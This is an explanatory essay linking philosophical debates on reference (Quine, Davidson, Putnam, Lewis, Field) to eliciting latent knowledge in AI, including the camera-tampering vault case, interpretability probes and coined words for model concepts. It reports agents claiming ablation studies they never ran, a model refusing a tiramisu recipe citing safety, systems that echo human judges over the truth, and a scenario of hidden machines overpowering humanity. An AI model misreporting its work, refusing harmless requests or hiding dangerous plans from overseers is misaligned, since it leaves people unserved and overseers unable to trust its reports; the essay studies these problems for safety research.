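No candidate for "phlogiston" fits the chemist's commitments well. An answerer can also have the opposite difficulty, in which several candidates fit everything the asker has said or might go on to say. Quine and Davidson expected this with every word, including "mouse" and "candle". An interpreter's evidence is which whole sentences speakers accept or reject, but she has to assign referents to individual words. If she changes the referent of one word, she can change others to compensate, so that every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false.

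### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine's linguist couldn't tell from speakers' assents to "Gavagai" whether the word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. The word could also refer to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, because anyone who sees a rabbit sees one of its stages.

The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so a "yes" seems to favour translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part". But she also has to translate "is the same as". If the speakers' phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", people who talk about rabbit parts would say "yes" too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this test. Mark Richard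 and Christopher Hookway replied that a translator can always keep the odd reading by changing how she translates some other word.

Quine concluded that no fact makes one of these readings correct, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of reference. Nimtz (2005), in *Referential Indeterminacy*, stresses that the thesis is about what facts there are, not what anyone can know, and doesn't depend on words being vague or ambiguous. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never settles a theory in physics either, yet nobody infers that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because two translators could agree on all of physics and still translate the same speaker differently.

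His answer assumes that observable behaviour is all there is to meaning. Gross suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience might provide evidence that watching and listening can't. This evidence might show that people who say "gavagai" keep track of whole animals. An AI system with only one typed question doesn't have this evidence, so it faces a tie whether or not Quine is right about the facts.

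Asking the speaker won't break this sort of tie. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014), Quine thought it trivially true, within one's own language, that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. But saying what someone else's word refers to means choosing a translation for it. If an answerer asked the chemist whether "mouse" referred to mice or to undetached mouse parts, he would say "Mice, of course", and the answerer would have to translate that reply too.

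### A proof with three chemists

An interpreter can also reassign words to things unrelated to their usual referents. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, gives a general recipe for this. It is easiest to follow with very few objects, so suppose that only three exist: Priestley, Lavoisier and Kirwan. Lavoisier died in 1794, Priestley in 1804 and Kirwan in 1812. The permuted reading below moves every name along by one person and adjusts every predicate to match.

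| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Priestley" | Priestley | Lavoisier |
| "Lavoisier" | Lavoisier | Kirwan |
| "Kirwan" | Kirwan | Priestley |
| "was French" | True of Lavoisier | True of Kirwan |
| "defended phlogiston in the 1780s" | True of Priestley and Kirwan | True of Lavoisier and Priestley |
| "outlived" | Priestley–Lavoisier, Kirwan–Lavoisier, Kirwan–Priestley | Lavoisier–Kirwan, Priestley–Kirwan, Priestley–Lavoisier |

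"Kirwan outlived Priestley" is true on the ordinary reading. On the permuted reading, "Kirwan" refers to Priestley and "Priestley" refers to Lavoisier. The sentence is still true, because the pair Priestley–Lavoisier is on the new list for "outlived". "Lavoisier defended phlogiston in the 1780s" is false on both readings.

To prove that this works for every sentence, let *f* be the function that maps Priestley to Lavoisier, Lavoisier to Kirwan, and Kirwan to Priestley. It never maps two people to the same person, and every person has someone mapped to them.

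1. **Simple sentences.** Suppose a name ordinarily refers to *a*, and a predicate is ordinarily true of the members of a set *E*. On the permuted reading the name refers to *f*(*a*), and the predicate is true of *f*(*x*) for each *x* in *E*. Since *f* keeps different people apart, *f*(*a*) is in the new set exactly when *a* is in *E*. The same holds for pairs.
2. **"Not", "and" and "or".** The truth value of a sentence built with these words depends only on the truth values of its parts, which haven't changed.
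3. **"Some" and "every".** By the first two steps, a person *x* fits a phrase such as "outlived Lavoisier and was not French" on the ordinary reading exactly when *f*(*x*) fits it on the permuted reading. Since *f* reaches everyone, somebody fits the phrase on one reading if and only if somebody fits it on the other, and likewise for everybody. Repeating the argument covers sentences with several such words.

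So every sentence keeps its truth value. The proof doesn't depend on there being three objects. Three objects allow six arrangements, counting the ordinary one, and ten allow 3,628,800. In general, if one assignment of referents gives acceptable truth conditions, endless others do too. Jackman calls this result the Permutation Principle.

Watching the speakers in more situations wouldn't help. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as on the usual reading.

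The permuted theory gives a roundabout truth condition. In Williams's example, "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, and "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa's best friend is the best friend of someone who runs. Davidson's interpreter could object and insist on the direct version, that Asa runs. But both conditions hold in the same circumstances, so she can't tell from speakers' behaviour which version to insist on. Williams adds in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that the principle Davidson needs to allow the roundabout version brings back an older problem for him, that of a theory on which "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

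### Making any theory true

A permutation preserves every sentence's truth value, but Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument shows that reinterpretation can also make false sentences true. Suppose someone's whole theory of the three chemists is the false claim that Lavoisier defended phlogiston in the 1780s and the other two did not. If an interpreter keeps the names' usual referents but takes "defended phlogiston in the 1780s" to be true of Lavoisier only, the theory is true on that reading.

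Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A speaker's words refer to whatever makes the speaker's total theory true, and nothing else constrains what they refer to.
2. A consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects, with referents for all the theory's words, in which the theory is true.
3. If the world has enough things in it, an interpreter can pair each object in the model with a real thing and give the words the corresponding real referents.
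4. The theory is true of the world under that assignment.
5. By step 1 the assignment is correct, so the theory is true.

A consistent theory could then be wrong only about how many things there are. Putnam directed the argument at realists who say that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could set, might be false. Lewis points out that the proof doesn't require the theory to be ideal. By the same proof, phlogiston theory, if consistent, would also be true, and metals would lose phlogiston when they burn. Wolfgang Schwarz emphasises that the paradox is about whether a total theory can be false at all, not about what particular words refer to.

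Step 1 is uncomfortably close to a principle of charity that maximizes truth over all of a speaker's words at once. The scores for "phlogiston" avoided the problem only because "metal", "charcoal" and "air" kept their ordinary referents. Lewis accepts this method for adding a few new words to a language whose other words already have referents, but it can't explain how those older words got theirs.

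The obvious remedy is to add a constraint, for instance that a word must refer to something that causes people to use it. Putnam replies that this is just more theory. The interpreter adds a sentence about causes to the total theory, and then finds a referent for "causes" that makes the sentence true. Lewis answers that the constraint requires the referents to actually *be* causes, whatever anyone says about them, and not just that a sentence about causes come out true. This seems right, though Lewis concedes that it won't win the dispute, since Putnam can ask what each word of the answer refers to.

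### Davidson's temperature scales

Davidson accepted the permutations and thought them harmless. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and people who use different scales don't disagree about how hot it is. Likewise, two interpreters can assign different referents to "Rome" and agree about which sentences are true, provided each keeps to one scheme. Davidson therefore thought there were several ways of recording the facts about meaning, whereas Quine concluded that there are no such facts.

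For the purpose of answering questions, Davidson is right that it makes no difference whether we choose the ordinary reading or the permuted one. "Did Kirwan outlive Priestley?" gets a "yes" on either reading, and "Who outlived Priestley?" gets "Kirwan". On the permuted reading, the person who fits the second question is Priestley, but the permuted name for him is "Kirwan". A trained system that learned a mixture of the two readings, however, would give wrong answers. "Priestley was French" is false on both readings, but true if the name has its permuted referent and the predicate has its ordinary interpretation.

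The objections to Davidson's tolerance are mostly about meaning. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, whose criticism Gross discusses, complain that it makes an interpreter treat sentences of her own language as equivalent when she knows they differ in meaning. For example, she has to accept both "There's a rabbit" and "There's an undetached rabbit part" as interpretations of one remark. *The Price of Inscrutability* objects to extreme indeterminacy because extending the permutations to words such as "I" undermines our grounds for trusting inferences, which are reliable only if the words keep their referents from one step to the next.

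The comparison with temperature also has a more practical limit, because it needs a rule for converting one reading into the other. The function *f* provides one for permutations. But Davidson also thought that when a speaker calls emeralds "blue", her interpreter may choose to take her to mean green or to take her to be wrong about emeralds. If she asks whether emeralds are blue, the first reading calls for "yes" and the second for "no", and no conversion rule makes these the same answer. If she does mean green, a "no" will lead her to think that emeralds aren't green.

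### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis wanted to exclude the strange readings altogether. He held that some things and classes are more natural than others, because real similarities and differences in the world mark them off. The more natural a thing or class is, the more eligible it is to be a referent. Green things form a more natural class than grue things, and silver things a more natural class than metal things. Even a jumbled object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe has boundaries that partly follow real divisions in nature. The least natural classes are the countless ones that are completely miscellaneous.

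On this view, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physicists discover, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions that connects them to the fundamental ones. The chains for cats and pencils are long, but the chain for a random collection of things is far longer. This blocks Putnam's argument, because the referents that would make a false theory true are usually random collections.

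Elliott points out that Lewis's theory is primarily about beliefs and desires, and that what matters most is how well an assignment of contents fits the causes and effects of a person's states. A state is a poor candidate for an intention to raise one's hand if it doesn't typically make the hand go up. Many assignments fit equally well, so Lewis adds what he calls principles of humanity, mainly to break ties. Naturalness is only one of these, though philosophers often take Lewis to mean that an interpreter should simply prefer the most natural candidate. Other principles limit what a person can find plausible before seeing evidence, or want for its own sake, so that a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible.

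Elliott adds that Lewis compared interpretation to measuring temperature. People use contents as labels to keep track of mental states, as they use numbers to keep track of temperatures. The principles of humanity help fix those labels, much as choosing a unit and a zero point fixes a temperature scale. Elliott doesn't consider naturalness essential to the theory. It has a larger role in *Putnam's Paradox*, where Lewis lets an interpreter accept a reading that makes fewer sentences true if it gives the words more natural referents. But Lewis was discussing words on Putnam's terms there, and he remarks that it would be better to start with attitudes.

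If Elliott is right, an answerer should consider naturalness only after finding candidates that fit. Otherwise, a bonus for naturalness could lift a poor candidate for "phlogiston" over the threshold. Naturalness also won't settle every tie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents rabbits as more eligible than undetached rabbit parts, but in a footnote Lewis says that parts and stages seem "only a little, if any, less eligible". His answer rules out the areas south of Italian cities but leaves Quine's original example largely unresolved.

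### Whose ranking of properties?

Lewis insists that theorists discover which properties are natural rather than make them so. If he is right, both the chemist and the answerer must respect the facts about naturalness, and either could be mistaken about them.

An answerer has to use its own theory to rank candidates by naturalness, and the speaker may have held a different one. In Priestley's chemistry, phlogiston is an ingredient common to metals, charcoal and sulphur, so the things that contain it form a highly natural class. In modern physics no such ingredient exists, and electrons are among the most natural things. Suppose that electrons and hydrogen had tied as candidates for "phlogiston". An answerer using the modern ranking would choose electrons, and would again interpret the chemist as talking about particles because of physics that nobody knew in 1775.

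Lewis could reply that electrons were just as natural in 1775 as they are now, so what "phlogiston" referred to never depended on anyone's knowledge. That is a good reply to the question of what makes a reading correct, but it doesn't help an answerer choose one. A chemist in 1850 would have ranked the candidates differently and had no way to notice the mistake. *Access to Reference Magnets Bitter Pill* (2017) takes seriously a similar worry from Tim Button and Jared Warren, who ask how creatures like us could have come to recognise nature's joints, if it has any.

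Simplicity is not neutral either. The permuted theory of "Asa runs" looks needlessly complicated in English, but Williams shows that an interpreter could make it look exactly as simple as the ordinary one by introducing one short name for the permuted referent and one short verb for the permuted predicate. An AI system may well have compact internal representations of things that a chemist could describe only at length, so what is simple for the system is weak evidence of what the chemist meant. Lewis proposes judging simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for the fundamental properties, but the answerer would have to know what those properties are.

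An answerer can still use naturalness to choose between readings when the asker would rank them the same way. Priestley would have ranked green as more natural than grue, and Rome as more natural than a patch of country 100 miles away. But when their rankings differ because their theories of matter differ, the answerer's ranking follows from its own chemistry, so it isn't independent evidence of what a believer in a different chemistry meant.

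### Newton's "mass"

Some ties survive all this and change the answer. The best-known example comes from Hartry Field, who argued in 1973 that "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, does not determinately refer to either of two quantities in relativity theory. In the terms of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it "partially refers" to both. One is rest mass, which is the same at every speed. The other is relativistic mass, which increases with speed:

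relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light.

Suppose a physicist who knows only Newton's mechanics asks whether an electron's mass depends on its speed. The answer is no if "mass" refers to rest mass, which is 0.511 MeV/c² at any speed, and yes if it refers to relativistic mass, which rises to about 0.852 MeV/c² at 0.8 of the speed of light.

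The physicist's beliefs fit rest mass and relativistic mass equally well. He believes that mass is the same at every speed, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. At 0.8 times the speed of light, an electron's momentum is about 0.681 MeV/c, but multiplying its rest mass by its velocity gives 0.409 MeV/c. If he would plainly give up one belief before the other, Jackman's weighted total would break the tie, but nobody had to choose between them at the speeds Newtonians studied. Most physicists today use "mass" for rest mass, but their usage doesn't settle what he meant by the word.

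At walking pace, an electron's rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about one part in 10¹⁷, far less than anyone can measure. A question about the mass of an electron moving that slowly therefore has one answer for every practical purpose, even though "mass" could refer to either quantity. Papineau takes a similar view of theoretical terms in general. Their definitions are usually imprecise, but this is normally harmless because it doesn't affect what the terms refer to.

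Under Field's rule for words with several candidate referents, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate, false if it is false on every candidate, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electron's mass depends on its speed | False | True | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same at every speed, and momentum is mass times velocity | False | False | False |
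| At 0.8 of light speed, an electron's mass is over 0.5 MeV/c² | True | True | True |

The third sentence is false, although neither half is false by itself. Applying the rule thus shows the Newtonian's mistake, which was to suppose that a single quantity plays both roles.

The answerer's own words may have the same defect. Field returns to the example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* and says that, for all we know, future physicists will find distinctions that we miss. Stephen Leeds denies that this makes sense for our own terms, because part of what we mean by "refers" is that our word "mass" refers to mass and nothing else. Quine said much the same about "rabbit". But even if Leeds is right, a later physicist could find two candidates for our word, just as we find two for Newton's.

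### Answering when the candidates agree

An answerer can turn Field's rule into a procedure:

1. Discard the candidates that fit the asker's commitments too poorly.
2. Discard any that both the asker and the answerer would rank as much less natural than another that fits equally well.
3. Work out the answer to the question on each candidate that remains.
4. If the answers agree, as closely as the asker needs, give that answer.
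5. If they disagree, treat the disagreement as something the asker needs to know.

This lets an answerer reply without deciding whether Quine was right. Reading a word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part" gives the same answer to any question, as long as the other words are adjusted to match. The same is true of permutations. The fourth step also depends on the asker's purpose. Rest mass and relativistic mass differ by 1 per cent at about 14 per cent of the speed of light, so at any lower speed a single figure is enough for someone who needs the mass only to within 1 per cent.

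The procedure also removes some of the instability in the scores for "phlogiston". With the lower threshold, electrons and hydrogen both qualified, and a small change in one weight could reverse the answer about the burning metal. Under Field's rule, both candidates remain and give different answers, so neither "yes" nor "no" is right. The procedure doesn't set the threshold, and an answerer that set it too low would find indeterminacy in every failed theory. The case for calling "mass" indeterminate is much stronger, because at ordinary speeds both of its candidates satisfy almost everything a Newtonian says.

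The answerer should mention both kinds of mass. If it said only "no", the physicist would go on multiplying rest mass by velocity and get the wrong momentum for every fast electron, and if it said only "yes", he would give up a belief that is true of rest mass. He needs to learn that two quantities, which nobody could tell apart at the speeds Newton studied, differ noticeably at high speed.

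## Training a system to translate between its world model and ours

The procedure for Newton's "mass" assumes the answerer can list candidate referents and work out an answer for each. Nobody gives a neural network such a list. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until its answers match those of human teachers, and this training gives it some interpretation of the teachers' words. That interpretation may fit every answer the teachers gave and still not be what they meant.

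Translating between a system's world model and ours is part of the problem AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check the report against what they see. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, formalized the problem as one in which the system and the person have different models of the world.

### Two world models and a map

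The person's world model has four parts:

*W* = (*S*, *P*, Ω, *O*)

*S* is the set of histories the person can conceive of, and *P* says how probable each one is. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and *O* gives the observation that each history would produce. To answer a question *q* after observing ω, an ideal reasoner with this model works out which histories are now likely and reads the answer off them:

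HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

The function Answer turns a question and a set of probabilities into a reply in ordinary language. For example, given a question about a cat, it might return "The cat was in the room but has probably just left."

The AI system's model, *W*′ = (*S*′, *P*′, Ω, *O*′), covers the same observations with different histories. It might contain no rigid objects, only small parts that can pass from one object to another, and it might classify plants without using the category "tree". To answer as its developers intend, the system needs a map *c* from its histories to the person's, which groups the parts into objects and sorts the plants into trees and other things:

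IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

What researchers call a *direct translator* infers what is happening in its own terms, translates the result into ours, and then answers. A *human simulator* computes HumanAnswer instead. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes such a system as reporting what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

The map *c* assigns referents to all of the person's words at once. Christiano assumes that the person's model is rich enough for an intended map to exist, which is reasonable for cats and trees but not for phlogiston. If charcoal contains phlogiston in every history in *S*, the set of histories the chemist can conceive of, then *c* must map to a history where it does, whatever the system knows. The system can answer that charcoal contains no phlogiston only if *S* includes histories in which the theory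 is wrong.

### A camera that plays a recording

Suppose that a system guards a diamond in a vault, and an operator who sees only the camera's video asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?" A thief could take the diamond and feed the camera's screen a recording made earlier. The recording looks perfect, except that the faint speckle in the picture repeats every few seconds. The operator has heard of such tricks but knows nothing about speckle. Before watching the video, both she and the system hold these (invented) probabilities:

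- The diamond is there and the camera is live: 0.989.
- The diamond is gone and the camera is live: 0.010.
- The diamond is gone and the screen is showing a recording: 0.001.

If the video shows the diamond, the operator rules out the middle case. Her probability that the diamond is there becomes 0.989/(0.989 + 0.001), or about 0.999. Repeating speckle doesn't change this, because she thinks it equally likely with a live camera and a recording. According to the system's model, a recording always produces repeating speckle and a live camera does so once in a million times. When the speckle repeats, its probability that the diamond is there is therefore

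(0.989 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.989 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

| What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | The diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, ordinary speckle | Yes | Yes | In the vault |
| Empty stand | No | No | Gone |
| Diamond, repeating speckle | No | Yes | Gone |

If no thief used a recording while the developers were collecting training examples, the examples all belong to the top two rows. Both policies answer all of these correctly, so adding more examples of the same kinds wouldn't separate them. The problem is worse if a thief did use a recording and fooled the operator, because her "yes" then goes into the training data as the correct answer, and training penalises the direct translator for disagreeing.

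The human simulator behaves as though it had a different map:

*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′))

The map *c*\* takes one of the system's histories, computes what the camera would show, and predicts what a person would infer from the picture. The intended map distinguishes the theft from the undisturbed vault, whereas *c*\* maps both to histories in which the diamond is almost certainly safe.

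Christiano worried that training would favour *c*\* because it may be simpler than *c*. A developer could write down *c*\* by specifying how people think the world works and what they would observe, but *c* has to relate two dissimilar models in detail. He wasn't confident in this argument.

Better observations would help to some extent. If guards occasionally opened the vault, the human simulator would have to predict what people conclude from the guards' reports as well as the video. Christiano considered having AI assistants design increasingly elaborate sensors until simulating people's conclusions became harder than translating. He suspected that a simulator could treat most of the sensors' complexity as a black box, which would make simulating easier again. People would also need someone to explain an unfamiliar sensor's readings, which recreates the original problem.

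### What the map leaves out

A direct translator also loses information. If the system's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, the translation *c* drops the bacteria and keeps only that Alice is ill and that illnesses are unpredictable. Christiano's more worrying example is a plan to build tiny machines that could overpower humanity. People have no concept of these machines, so the translated plan seems to leave humans in charge.

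He came to think that this was probably not the severe problem he had expected. He thought people mainly want such a system to keep them safe and able to think things through, so that they can learn about the machines later and decide then. To interfere with that, the machines must eventually do something that people have words for. For example, they might slightly bias events in people's brains that everyone had taken to be random, so that people choose to make more paperclips. A person could understand that the events favour paperclips without understanding how the machines work. And if the system chose the plan because of its distant effects, it must have represented those effects somehow, so a translator could report them. He tentatively concluded that events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences they can understand, provided that people have AI help as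 capable as whatever they are up against.

The argument works only if somebody asks about the consequences. Suppose a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth, but every organ would work, so the answer to "Will the dog be healthy?" would still seem to be yes. An owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules could understand the answer to "Will it be able to eat?" but would have no reason to ask. The same operation on the diamond would make no difference to anyone. To decide which of these facts to mention, the system needs to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and *c* doesn't contain that.

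### Charity as a training objective

Even if training is guaranteed to produce a translator and not a simulator, the translator may misinterpret the network. In logical terms, the teachers' answers are a set of sentences, the network's internal states are the things those sentences might be about, and a translator is an interpretation that pairs each word with something in the network. Training looks for an interpretation that makes the sentences true, but, as in Putnam's argument, there are usually many. One might pair "diamond" with whatever in the network stands for eggs and adjust the other words to compensate. The larger the network is relative to the number of answers, the more such interpretations are possible. A person translating between French and English can be corrected by speakers of either language, but here only the teachers can correct the translator, because the network gives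 no sign when its states are misinterpreted.

This training objective is a version of the principle of charity. Like Wilson's rule, it favours the interpretation that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. But Wilson's interpreter kept the meanings of Charles's other words fixed, while training can reinterpret all of the speaker's words.

Suppose the operator has given 1,000 answers about the vault, and recordings fooled her ten times. If "The diamond is in the vault" is interpreted as a claim about the diamond, 990 of her answers are correct. If it is interpreted as a claim that the screen shows a diamond, all 1,000 are correct, so training selects for this second interpretation. The resulting system gives accurate answers to a question about the screen, which the operator never asked. Charity changes the meaning of her question because the objective rewards interpretations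 that make all her answers correct, including the ten she got wrong.

Davidson's interpreter would not make this mistake. She would see that a recording fooled the operator just as a hose fooled Kurt, and would count the ten answers as explicable errors. The training objective takes off ten points for the same judgement. It treats every answer the speaker gives as true, which Davidson never recommended. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* notes in a footnote that any theory of what a state represents should allow for the state to misrepresent. An objective that rewards interpreting every false sentence so that it comes out true works against this condition.

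Developers could train only on answers that somebody has checked by opening the vault. This would remove the penalty for the right interpretation but give it no advantage, because both interpretations would score 1,000 on live video. The choice between them would then depend on what else training favours.

A translator could also use a different interpretation for each question. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true on some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. The translator could therefore predict what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation on which the network's states make it true. It would give the same answers as a human simulator. Wilson's rule prevents this by giving each name one referent throughout, but counting correct answers doesn't enforce a constant referent.

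### Penalties for complicated and discontinuous maps

Developers can penalise complexity, so that when two interpretations have the same score, training favours the one with the shorter description. This should rule out interpreting "diamond" as eggs. The compensating changes make the description longer, and since few things in the world have exactly the same structure, new examples will usually expose a scheme that relies on a coincidence. The penalty is much less effective against the human simulator, which doesn't rely on a coincidence. Both policies need a model of the world and an understanding of English. The direct translator must also specify *c*, while the simulator must specify the human model *W*, which it can shorten by using the fact that *W* and *W*′ describe the same world. *W* is likely to be short because people probably arrived at it by looking for simple ideas that predict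 well, but no similar process has kept *c* short.

Christiano also considered requiring continuity. Take the theft with a perfect recording, and change it slightly so that the recording visibly skips. The human simulator's answer jumps from "The diamond is there" to "Someone has tampered with the camera", although the diamond was missing both times. The direct translator's answer doesn't change. A training objective could penalise such jumps by requiring that changing a situation and then translating it give about the same result as translating it and then making the change:

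*c*(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) ≈ *f*(*t*, *c*(*s*′))

Here *t* is a change described in ordinary language, such as turning the camera slightly left, *f*′ makes that change in the system's model, and *f* makes it in the person's model.

This idea is attractive because it uses information about how cases are related, which a count of correct answers ignores. The difficulty is with *f*′, because somebody has to find out which internal state of the network corresponds to "the same situation, but the recording skips". The easiest way is to ask what the camera would then show, which reintroduces *c*\*. Christiano found no way around this. Continuity also requires judging which changes are small, and the example of the mirror-image dog suggests that what counts as small can differ from one kind of thing to another.

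### Looking inside the network

Both penalties treat the network's states as raw material for an interpretation. Developers could instead find out what the states already represent, for example by tracking each concept from when the network first learns it. "Neptune" names a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Similarly, if developers know that the next batch of training data will teach a network to recognise cats, they can watch for a new mechanism that responds to cats, label it, and track it as the network grows.

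This resembles Kitcher's baptismal mode of reference and has the same *qua* problem, since a mechanism that developed from pictures of cats might represent either cats or pictures of cats. The developers need this distinction for the vault. The mechanism's history narrows the candidates, but separating these two takes examples in which a cat is present without its picture, or a picture is present without the cat.

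Developers could also train the translator on the judgements of experts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. The experts would say what some parts of the network represent, and the translator would learn to do the same for parts that nobody had examined. It would copy the experts' systematic mistakes, but it would at least have to use the structure of the network. The experts' methods are still limited. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) says that researchers have found neurons that store particular facts and have extracted millions of features from commercial models, but that turning internal representations into concepts people understand remains hard.

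AI systems such as Claude and Gemini can now do some of the experts' interpretability research when instructed, according to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. It reports that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies, which disable part of a network to see what changes, but their code showed they had not. A translator trained on those reports would learn some of its translations from invented results.

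Another approach avoids translating "diamond" at all. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a network that predicts the pattern of observations expected when the diamond stays in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation of this prediction in the network's mechanism, then check whether a new prediction has the same explanation. The diamond ordinarily stays in the picture because diamonds stay where people leave them, but a recording would keep it there for a different reason. This approach is closer to Davidson than the training objective is, because researchers would ask *why* someone would hold the sentence true. But the Center says it doesn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation. And if there is no efficient way to tell tampering from its absence, no objective will teach a network to do it, just as rewarding a network for spotting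 primes would be futile if there were no quick test for them.

### Chalmers's computational interpretation

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers asks about a neural network what Lewis asked about Karl. He starts from computational facts instead of physical ones. These include the network's structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. He calls this computational interpretation. It is more practical than Lewis's task because researchers can get nearly all the computational facts about a network.

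The practical goal is a *thought log*, a running list of what the system believes and aims at. For a chess program, a simple log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers insists that the log contain whole propositions, not just active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to.

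He divides the evidence about what a state represents into *information*, which is what the state correlates with, and *use*, which is what the state causes. Researchers in 2023 looked for both in a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether there was a black piece on a given square. They then altered the activity so that the probe would report a white piece, and the network chose moves that suited a white piece. The change in moves showed that the network was using the state as a record of the board, which the correlation alone could not show.

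The same test would separate the two interpretations of "The diamond is in the vault". On ordinary video, a state that tracks the diamond and a state that tracks its picture correlate equally well with the sentence. If researchers switch off the state that tracks the diamond, the network should start predicting that a guard who opens the door will find an empty stand, while still predicting that the screen will show a diamond. The test doesn't use the operator's answers, so her mistakes can't distort it.

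Chalmers thinks a full thought log is probably decades away. A probe can detect only the propositions its makers thought to look for. To train it, they also need enough cases where they already know the truth, which is easy for Othello but hard elsewhere. Sparse auto-encoders, networks that re-express another network's activity as a few active units out of millions, don't need a list of propositions in advance. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The unit for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to other bridges, so there is some doubt about what even this well-known example represents. Models that write out their reasoning already produce something like a thought log, but the written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer.

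He also allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and says that logging them may need new notation.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words for both human and machine concepts. In Christiano's scheme, *c* translates the system's concepts into the person's model and loses whatever doesn't fit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would enlarge the person's model instead. They cite a study in which four world-champion chess players learned concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, which suggests that people can be taught concepts that are foreign to them.

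Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word was meant to make answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's model Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. As a result, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of guessing a randomly chosen target within 100 tries, compared with 69 per cent within ten tries for random guessing. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied far more.

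Another word, which they write as "good" with a subscript *m* for "machine", went in the other direction. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each request, and trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for a response that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. Asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe, citing safety. It gave the first kind of response an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The gap is small, but the subscript is still useful because it reminds people that the model's standard of quality may not be theirs. An answerer that wrote "phlogiston" for electrons would lose that kind of reminder.

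New words still need explaining, and a model's explanation can mislead. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma new words for seven kinds of response, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers, then asked it what the words meant. To test a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far it moved Gemma's responses from normal towards the training examples. Averaged over the seven concepts, the words themselves produced 92 per cent of the full change, long definitions that a stronger model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire produced 83 per cent, and Gemma's first one-word synonym produced 25 per cent.

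Some synonyms worked although no English speaker would have chosen them. In an earlier informal trial, Gemma had produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different model, cutting Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. A person who read "lack" in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the definition, even though it worked quite well for the machine. The test is valuable because it measures a definition's effect on behaviour rather than whether it sounds right, but two definitions with the same effects could still refer to different things.

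### Experiments where the teacher can't help

To test whether a system reports knowledge its teachers lack, researchers need cases in which they know the truth but the training method has no access to it. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises an early approach from 2023, in which Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes could often still recover the right answer from the models' middle layers.

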